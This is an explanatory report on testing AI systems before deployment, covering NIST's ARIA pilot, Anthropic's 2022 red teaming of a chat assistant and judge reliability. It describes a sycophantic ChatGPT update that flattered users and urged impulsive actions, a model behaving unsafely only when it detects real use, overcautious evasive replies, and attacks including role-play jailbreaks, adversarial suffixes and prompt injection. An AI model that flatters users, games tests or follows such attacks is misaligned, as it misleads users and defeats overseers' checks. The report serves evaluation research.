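# Testing AI systems before and during deployment, and choosing where to deploy them

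## What deployment testing is and what makes a setting risky

Deployment testing means finding out how an AI system will behave in the particular setting where people will use it, and using the results to decide whether to deploy it there. Much of this testing happens before release, as pre-deployment evaluation, but some has to continue afterwards because real users do things no tester thought of. The setting, or deployment context, includes the users, their task, the system's tools and permissions, and safeguards such as filters, monitoring and human approval. It also includes the people affected by the system's output, who may never use the system themselves.

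Much of the published research on AI testing is about models, but a model is only part of what people use. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's government AI safety institute (AISI), treats the model as the engine and the system as the whole product built around it, including documents it can look up, input and output filters, memory, and tools. The same fault takes different forms in different products. If a model tends to produce false information, a general chatbot built on it may give a false historical fact, and a customer-service chatbot may state a refund policy that doesn't exist. An agent, a system that acts through tools over many steps, may pay out the wrong refund or report a payment it never made.

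*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical products that run on the same model. The first passes a user's question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and shows its first reply. The second instructs the model to ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The model's benchmark scores would not help a hospital choose between the products, because both have the same scores. In the paper's notation, behaviour is B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the software and instructions around it, and C the context of use, so measuring M alone does not determine B.

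A company apparently can't test the wrapping once and then reuse it with any model. Vishwarupe and colleagues also ran an experiment with three leading models, four sets of instructions and 180 transcripts. Telling the models to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged. Testers therefore need to test the model and wrapping together. Tests of the model alone are still useful, because they are cheap and every product built on the model can use the results, but they establish less than people often assume.

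### Three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a programme to address this problem, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of test: model testing, red teaming and field testing. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks in the pilot. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious ones. A chatbot that had to avoid television spoilers stood in for one guarding private or dangerous information. A meal planner stood in for systems that tailor themselves to a user, and a travel planner for systems that confidently state falsehoods. An application could fail by revealing information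 it should withhold or by refusing to give information it should provide. Without the second rule, a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Model testing in ARIA means running an automated script of fixed prompts. The script for the spoiler task had three: a request for no *Friends* spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22, followed by two questions about Chandler's and Monica's love interests. Such a test is quick and repeatable, and it treats every application alike. It cannot show what a person would have asked next or done with the answer. If a fixed test is public, its questions can also leak into a model's training data and raise the model's score.

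Red teaming means deliberately trying to make the system behave harmfully. NIST's red teamers were told to break the rules of each task, for instance by getting the meal planner to put an allergen in a recipe. A successful attack proves that the failure is possible and shows how to produce it, but it doesn't measure the failure's prevalence, which is how often it happens in ordinary use. Results are usually summarized as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that judges count as having produced the harm. This rate depends heavily on who was attacking and how hard they tried. Kaur (2026) also argues, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that if a method of attack works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike, its result can't be used to distinguish between them.

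In a field test, recruited people do a realistic task in their own way. The ARIA testers planned a meal around their own diets, stopped when they had what they needed, and then filled in a questionnaire about, among other things, how likely they were to cook it. Of the three levels of testing, this one comes closest to showing how often harm arises and for whom. It is also slow and small in scale. NIST's annotators labelled 508 conversations across all three kinds of test in the pilot, which is far too few to catch a rare failure. The pilot also used stand-ins for real risks, and Schwartz and colleagues left it to later rounds to establish whether a chatbot that withholds a plot twist will also withhold a medical record.

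The three kinds of test can disagree about the same product. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the pilot's application and task pairs, on a scale where 10 is the greatest risk:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

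NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, so each row of the table should be read on its own. Each application scored worst on a different test. With only the model test, A would have seemed nearly flawless. C did badly on eight scripted prompts about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, one of which asked for them "the more raw, the better", but did much better with people planning real meals.

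The scores are not fully comparable, because the red-teaming and field scores average the annotators' labels with the testers' impressions, while the model-testing score uses only the labels. On the labels alone, B's field score falls to 3.58, slightly below its 3.75 for red teaming. Three examples can show little more than that the tests sometimes give different results. NIST has since moved towards helping organisations build their own tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft from August, sets out four stages for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and a NIST planning manual for ARIA-style tests followed in September.

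### What makes a setting risky

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. Both depend on the setting as much as on the model. Seven features matter most: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how vulnerable the users are, how much the system may do without being asked, how exposed it is to attackers, how widely people use it, and whether a person can catch its errors in time.

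The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) illustrates severity with a robot that spills water, which is a nuisance in a laboratory but worse in the home of someone who needs care. Reversibility is a separate matter. A company can usually recover a mistaken refund, even a large one, but no one can undo the leak of a medical record or a dose that a patient has already taken.

The evidence on vulnerable users is more direct. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from three leading models. They had another AI model rate the safety of each answer, once for a generic user and once for a specific person described in a profile written by professionals. The answers scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a profile, but the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people. For people with few vulnerabilities,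 they scored as high as before or higher. The researchers did not check the rating model against human experts, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its size. Adding information about the user to the prompt did not close the gap, even when it included up to five facts that professionals had picked as the most relevant.

The more a system can do without human approval, the fewer chances people have to stop a mistake. A chatbot that only answers questions does most of its harm through a person who acts on the answer, while an agent that can send messages, make payments or delete files can cause harm directly. Permissions also increase the damage an attacker can do. If a system reads web pages or incoming email, strangers can plant instructions in the text for it to follow, a technique called prompt injection. A low failure rate is less reassuring under attack, because an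 attacker can search for a rare failure and trigger it repeatedly, while ordinary users encounter it only by accident.

Scale increases the expected number of failures, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) expresses as the number of queries times the failure rate per query. A rate that looks negligible in a test can therefore mean steady harm in a popular product. Failures also tend to occur together. The NSF workshop gave the example of a fleet of driverless cars that all make the same unsafe choice because they share the same software, whereas one bad human driver harms only the people nearby.

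Product designers most easily overrate the last feature, a person who can catch errors. A reviewer needs time, enough knowledge to notice errors, and something to check the output against. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that most users are not AI experts and will need guidance and training to know when to overrule a recommendation. Tests seldom cover this. Vishwarupe and colleagues audited eleven well-known benchmarks and found none that scored whether an answer helps the user verify it.

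The features also compound. A coding assistant that proposes a change to a programmer, who reads it and runs it on a test copy, is in a low-risk setting. If the same assistant can alter a live payment system overnight, its mistakes can do more harm, it acts more autonomously, and no one reviews its changes first. Laws and developers' own policies turn judgements like these into lists of restricted uses, but testers will find them more useful for deciding how much testing a setting needs. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued at the same workshop for ranking risks by their possible effect on vulnerable people and large groups, even where those risks are hard to measure.

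### What a clean test can rule out

If testers try a system many times and nothing goes wrong, they can use a short calculation to work out how high the true failure rate could still be.

Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one use, and let n be the number of independent tests. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

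(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. It has been familiar in medicine since 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe.

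With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to 30 failures over the same number of uses would take a million clean tests. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 10,000 tries has about a 95% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without a single failure. Harms this rare but still serious at scale are called tail risks, and developers have to estimate them by other means, as OpenAI has tried to do.

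The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often are not. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families, such as ten wordings of one idea, and a model that handles one wording will probably handle the others. Kaur's rough correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. For families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the thousand tests count as about 526 and the bound nearly doubles, to 0.57%.

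A worse problem arises when the tests do not resemble real use. The bound applies only to the kinds of cases the testers sampled, so testing a thousand short questions in English puts no limit on failures in hour-long conversations in Polish. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use. Real attacks may look more like the tests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that would settle the question. Developers also tend to test the uses they have in mind. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes that this can miss interactions with other companies' systems, which appear only once the product is running alongside them.

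Even testing a model on exact copies of users' prompts may not show how it will behave in real use if it can tell that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes the extreme case, a model that behaves unsafely only when it encounters a cue that is common in real use but rare in tests. Even a long record of safe test results would then reveal very little about real use. More practically, Singapore AISI advises copying the real system's tools, filters and memory, and comparing invented test cases with logs of real use, though no such logs exist for a setting where nobody has deployed a system yet.

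## Anthropic's 2022 red teaming of a chat assistant

In February 2022 the AI company Anthropic argued that developers cannot fully predict the harms of a large language model, so they must search for them before release. Later that year it published the results of one such search, in which paid workers attacked a chat assistant almost 39,000 times. The models are now obsolete, but developers still use versions of the method and researchers still disagree about how to score it.

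### Predictable on average, unpredictable in detail

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, began with what developers can predict. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, training data and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for this "scaling law":

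L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

As the number of parameters N and the amount of data D grow, the loss L falls towards a lower limit, e. Researchers fit the other constants to models they have already trained, so a company can estimate a much larger model's average performance before paying to train it.

A model's abilities are much harder to predict than its loss. Loss is an average over a huge range of text, and any one skill affects only a tiny part of it, so a skill can appear without visibly changing the average. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. Their clearest example is three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, every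 version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion version scored 60%. The success rate of Google's program-writing models rose from 6% to 13% when their size doubled, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase.

Some of this suddenness may come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that a test can make steady improvement look like a jump if it gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently with probability q. It then gets the whole answer right with probability q³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers would correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% on single digits, which is a much steadier climb. However, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du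 and colleagues, who found that some abilities still have a tipping point when researchers use smooth measures.

The dispute matters less for deployment than it might seem, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong for the person who needs it. Performance on particular tasks also remains hard to forecast. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple trends under controlled conditions, but those trends frequently break in realistic ones.

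A developer may not know which abilities to check. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss anything. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic believed that nobody should use a language model to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and they tested their own models on the task for that reason. They used records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which included scores from COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92, although its false-alarm rates were higher for both groups. The ability and the bias both grew with model size, and a developer would not have found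 either without testing for them.

Some harms grow predictably, such as rude and disrespectful output, which rose smoothly with model size. But developers can only forecast harms that someone has already thought to measure, so Ganguli and colleagues recommended red teaming before deployment, using both fixed test sets and people who hold long conversations with the model.

### How the workers attacked the assistant

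Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers asked them to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested a few topics, but left the workers to come up with the rest and to decide what counted as harmful.

For each attack, a worker wrote a short description of the plan and then talked with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). On Mechanical Turk, a task of five conversations paid between $7.50 and $9.50. The workers completed 38,961 attacks in all.

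The workers did not know which model they were attacking. Anthropic assigned them at random to models of three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

- **Plain model.** It had one sample conversation to imitate, so that it would answer like an assistant. It served as the control.
- **Prompted model.** It had 14 sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
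- **Rejection sampling.** The prompted model wrote 16 replies, a separate "preference model" ranked them, and the worker saw the two that it ranked least harmful.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).** Anthropic trained the prompted model further, to write replies that the preference model would score highly.

Anthropic trained the preference model on the red-team workers' choices between pairs of replies, so that it learned to predict which of two replies a person would find less harmful. The largest prompted model received 17,739 of the attacks because its conversations supplied this training data. The researchers also used the preference model for the experiment's other measure of success, which was the lowest harmlessness score it assigned to any reply in each conversation.

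### What showing two replies does

Ganguli and colleagues showed workers two replies per turn, partly to find failures faster. If each reply has a 0.1 chance of being harmful, the chance that both are harmless is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that the worker sees at least one harmful reply rises from 0.10 to 0.19 per turn. Over four turns, it rises from 0.34 to 0.57. An ordinary user sees one reply at a time, so the assistant would look considerably worse in this experiment than in use, even if users attacked it just as hard.

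The true effect was probably smaller than this, because the calculation assumes that every prompt has the same 0.1 chance of drawing a harmful reply. If one prompt in ten always drew a harmful reply and the other nine never did, the average would still be 0.1, but a second reply would make no difference.

Taking more replies per request can raise an attack's measured success rate enough to outweigh every other factor. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to criticize a published comparison of two attack methods, which had scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 replies per request in which to succeed, while the other had one. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once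 in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 2, taking 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies more random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best purpose-built attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

An attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many tries each attack had. All four types of model in Anthropic's test gave two replies per turn, so this distorted comparisons between the models less than it distorted the absolute rates.

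### Which models resisted

The RLHF models became harder to attack by harmlessness score as they got larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. This result, the paper's best known, is weaker than it sounds because the workers' ratings of their own attacks showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Anthropic had also trained the RLHF models to earn high scores from the same kind of preference model that then graded them, and such training can raise a model's scores more than it improves safety as people judge it. The workers' ratings are crude and may have hidden a real improvement, but they are the more independent measure.

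Rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack overall, although the largest RLHF model matched its harmlessness score. Ganguli and colleagues thought that the assistant often resisted attacks by being evasive. The workers' task did not penalize unhelpful answers, whereas NIST's later pilot did. A hospital or bank that chose a model on these scores alone might have got one that dodged customers' questions. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless replies, found that training on this data can make models overcautious, and that the effect varies across demographic groups.

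Rejection sampling still let harmful replies through. If each of the 16 replies had an independent 0.1 chance of being harmful and the ranking were perfect, the worker would see a harmful one only when at least 15 of the 16 were harmful, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion. Either the preference model misjudged some replies, or some conversations had reached a point where almost any reply would be harmful. Generating more candidates would do little to fix either problem.

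The result for the prompted model is the most useful for choosing tests. Anthropic had previously found that the safety prompt reduced toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a fixed set of text openings that a model has to continue. Against live attackers, the prompted model did no better than the plain one on either measure. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. The two results could both be correct, since a safeguard may protect users who would get harmful output by accident but fail against people who try to produce it. A developer who ran only the fixed test would not have discovered that failure.

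The researchers also asked reviewers to label the subject of 1,000 of the attacks. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attacks involving non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Reviewers often used the label "Other", which suggests that a list of harms drawn up in advance would have missed some.

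### How good the measure was

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks. That figure combines attacks on different models, and nearly half targeted the one model whose conversations Anthropic needed for training. It isn't the failure rate of any product, which developers have to estimate from ordinary traffic.

People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers read each of the 1,000 conversations and rated it from 0 to 4. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement among the four raters (the attacker and the reviewers) with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.32, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as yes. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. If 35% of the attacks were successes, a kappa of 0.49 would mean that two raters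 agreed about 77% of the time, compared with 55% by chance. This much agreement is enough to detect a large difference between models, but a gap of a few percentage points could easily come from the choice of raters.

The attacks were much less varied than one would expect from their number. About 80% came from roughly 50 people, or 15% of the workers. Some of them used templates, such as repeatedly asking for an insulting term for a given group that began with a given letter, which was a quick way to earn money when paid by the task. Kaur's correction for related tests would count these roughly 31,000 attacks, some 620 per person, as only about 4,300 independent ones, even if the correlation between one person's attacks were just 0.01.

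To check whether this concentration had distorted their comparisons, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the plan and the recruitment platform. The main results held, which is good evidence that prolific workers did not create the differences between models. However, this check can't show how the models would respond to attacks that those workers never thought of.

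The researchers acknowledged that several kinds of attack were missing from the data. Nobody asked for help writing harmful software, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. Nobody tried role-play attacks either, although Anthropic's staff had found that the RLHF model would drop its restraint if asked to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", named after a notoriously offensive message board. A few hours of informal probing by people who know a system can therefore reveal a class of failure that tens of thousands of paid attacks miss.

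The workers also could not always tell whether they had succeeded. Some asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether these workers knew enough chemistry to recognise a working answer. They might have rated confident nonsense as dangerous, or overlooked an answer that was dangerous. Ganguli and colleagues proposed bringing in specialist organisations.

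The last gap is that the workers attacked an open-ended assistant, so the results do not carry over to the same model inside an autocomplete tool, a recommendation system or a larger product. The assistant could also only write text, so the red teaming did not cover attacks on agents, which came later.

### How researchers judge success now

Most red teaming today relies on software to decide which attacks worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the attacks.

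Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by having different judges label the same replies. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, adding to each request a string of characters that a program had optimised to overcome the model's refusals. Eight automated evaluators judged the 1,040 replies, and the first author labelled them by hand. The table shows the human labels and the results for five of the evaluators, with each evaluator's errors measured against the 48 successful attacks that the first author found.

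| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

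Llama 3 looked like the safer model under the HarmBench classifier and the less safe one under OpenAI's moderation tool, though only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels show little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews written by Llama 3. The moderation tool scored replies without the requests and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

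The eight evaluators were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but most of those were obvious failures of the attack. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. An evaluator can judge whether the model did what it was told or whether its reply could hurt anyone. One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce. A search for refusal phrases would count that harmless reply as a success. The success rate also depends on the threshold. When one judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

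Wan and colleagues had a single human labeller, one set of English requests and two small models, so the exact figures shouldn't be carried elsewhere. The general problem follows from arithmetic in any case. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that a judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the success rate that the judge will report on average:

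reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will give a measured success rate of 5.85%, and most of the attacks it flags will have failed. Comparing models doesn't cancel out the error, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%.

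*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how unreliable an automated judge can be under attack. People confirmed only 1,437 of 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. Attacks that make thousands of attempts per request are especially prone to such false positives, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

Returning to human judges only partly solves the problem. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, agreement on whether a reply was harmful averaged a kappa of 0.31, about what Anthropic found in 2022. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), which used 17 raters, reports much higher agreement, from 0.69 to 0.82 on a similar scale for the individual models listed. That study put standard refusals in a separate category, which may have made agreement easier. Adding raters won't necessarily settle the hard cases, because *PluriHarms*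 (2026) found that disagreement depends systematically on who the raters are and what kind of harm they are considering. If doubtful cases can be marked as ambiguous, someone still has to decide how to count them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attacks, of which 52 were classed as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attacks count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

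The instructions can also affect the results before anyone judges the attacks. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and gave them to an AI attacker that made 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined harm. People may respond differently from an AI attacker, but the finding is a good reason to publish the instructions with the results, as Anthropic did.

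Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, check the automated judge against a small sample labelled by people, publish the judge's prompt and threshold, and try more than one judge when comparing models. A company deciding whether to deploy a model should base its criterion on the setting where the model will be used. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed looking first at what a model produces in its intended use, then having people label those outputs, and only then attacking the model. They tried this on GPT-3 to elicit false statements. When they used a ready-made classifier of true and false claims, their automated attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably labelled false. When they used a classifier built from 20,000 of GPT-3's statements, which people had labelled as true, false or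 neither, the attacker found prompts about US politics that elicited what looked like misinformation.

Human red teaming continues alongside automated red teaming, with narrower tasks and better incentives. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), a study of which instructions a model should obey when they conflict, 127 paid workers competed for bounties and could refine their attacks as they went. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against a version with further training, and 7.1% when a monitor also checked that version's output. The same pool of workers attacked all three systems on the same types of task, so the lower success rates are good evidence that the training and the monitor helped against this kind of attack.

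## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o, its most widely used model, sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement instead of better answers. Red teamers test what a model will do for someone trying to misuse it, but this update behaved badly with people who had no such intention.

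Users soon shared screenshots of the fawning replies, some of which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* calls laughable and others worrisome. More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems.

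### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. Part of the work is reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write replies that score well on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

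The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose training scores each reply for quality and for user approval, and approval has a weight of w:

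reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and replies are scored with weight w on approval and 1 − w on quality. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 1/3, and at 0.4 the scores are 0.72 to 0.68. If w starts at 0.2 and three changes each add 0.06, any one of them looks harmless because it raises w only to 0.26. Together they raise it to 0.38, and the flattering reply scores higher. Only a sycophancy test of the combined model could reveal the problem.

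### What each check measured

OpenAI's first check was a set of offline evaluations, which developers run before any user gets the model. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process. A basic test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build. A tester can ask the same question twice, leaning towards opposite answers, and see whether the model agrees both times.

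OpenAI experts who design model behaviour and know the Model Spec well then spent time talking with the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, which reflected a real problem but was too vague to check. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. A person who wants encouragement to cut off a relative or quit a job is not malicious, and the subject of their question may not be on any list of dangerous topics. OpenAI measured some other misbehaviour, including deception and made-up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It reserved red teaming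 for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle.

The last step was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

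OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and the unease of a few experts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The original reasoning had some merit, since experts who try every new model will often find one slightly odd, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But a personality update was hardly urgent, and OpenAI could have delayed the launch while the testers worked out what was bothering them.

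### Why users' approval could not reveal the harm

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it measured much the same thing the new training signal rewarded. In the example above, a trial judged by approval sets w to 1, so the flattering reply wins by 0.9 to 0.5 and its lower quality doesn't count. A larger trial would only have measured approval more precisely. The preference-model scores in Anthropic's 2022 experiment had a similar weakness.

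User ratings are still useful, and OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings work badly when users enjoy reading a reply that is harmful to act on. The harm may also come days after the user rates the reply. OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

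Users in the trial had approved of the update, but user feedback helped to expose the problem once everyone had it. This was probably because OpenAI reduced the trial results to totals of clicks and usage, whereas after the launch people could describe what was wrong and compare screenshots.

### The rollback and the new launch rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and could not undo the advice that the model had already given.

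OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or personality issues, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its trials and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

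Two of the other changes look weaker. OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users would try a model early and comment on it. Their comments would be more detailed than a thumbs-up, but people who volunteer to test early software are unlikely to include many in a crisis. The company also planned to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time, so this measure could repeat the original mistake over a longer period.

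### Who was using ChatGPT

ChatGPT was nominally a general chat product for writing text and answering questions. OpenAI admitted that people were using it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. The deployment context had become riskier because people were bringing different problems to ChatGPT.

In October 2025 OpenAI first estimated how many of these users might be vulnerable. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and this group overlaps with the other two.

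These small percentages amount to many people because ChatGPT has so many users. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, so the same share would have been 750,000 people.

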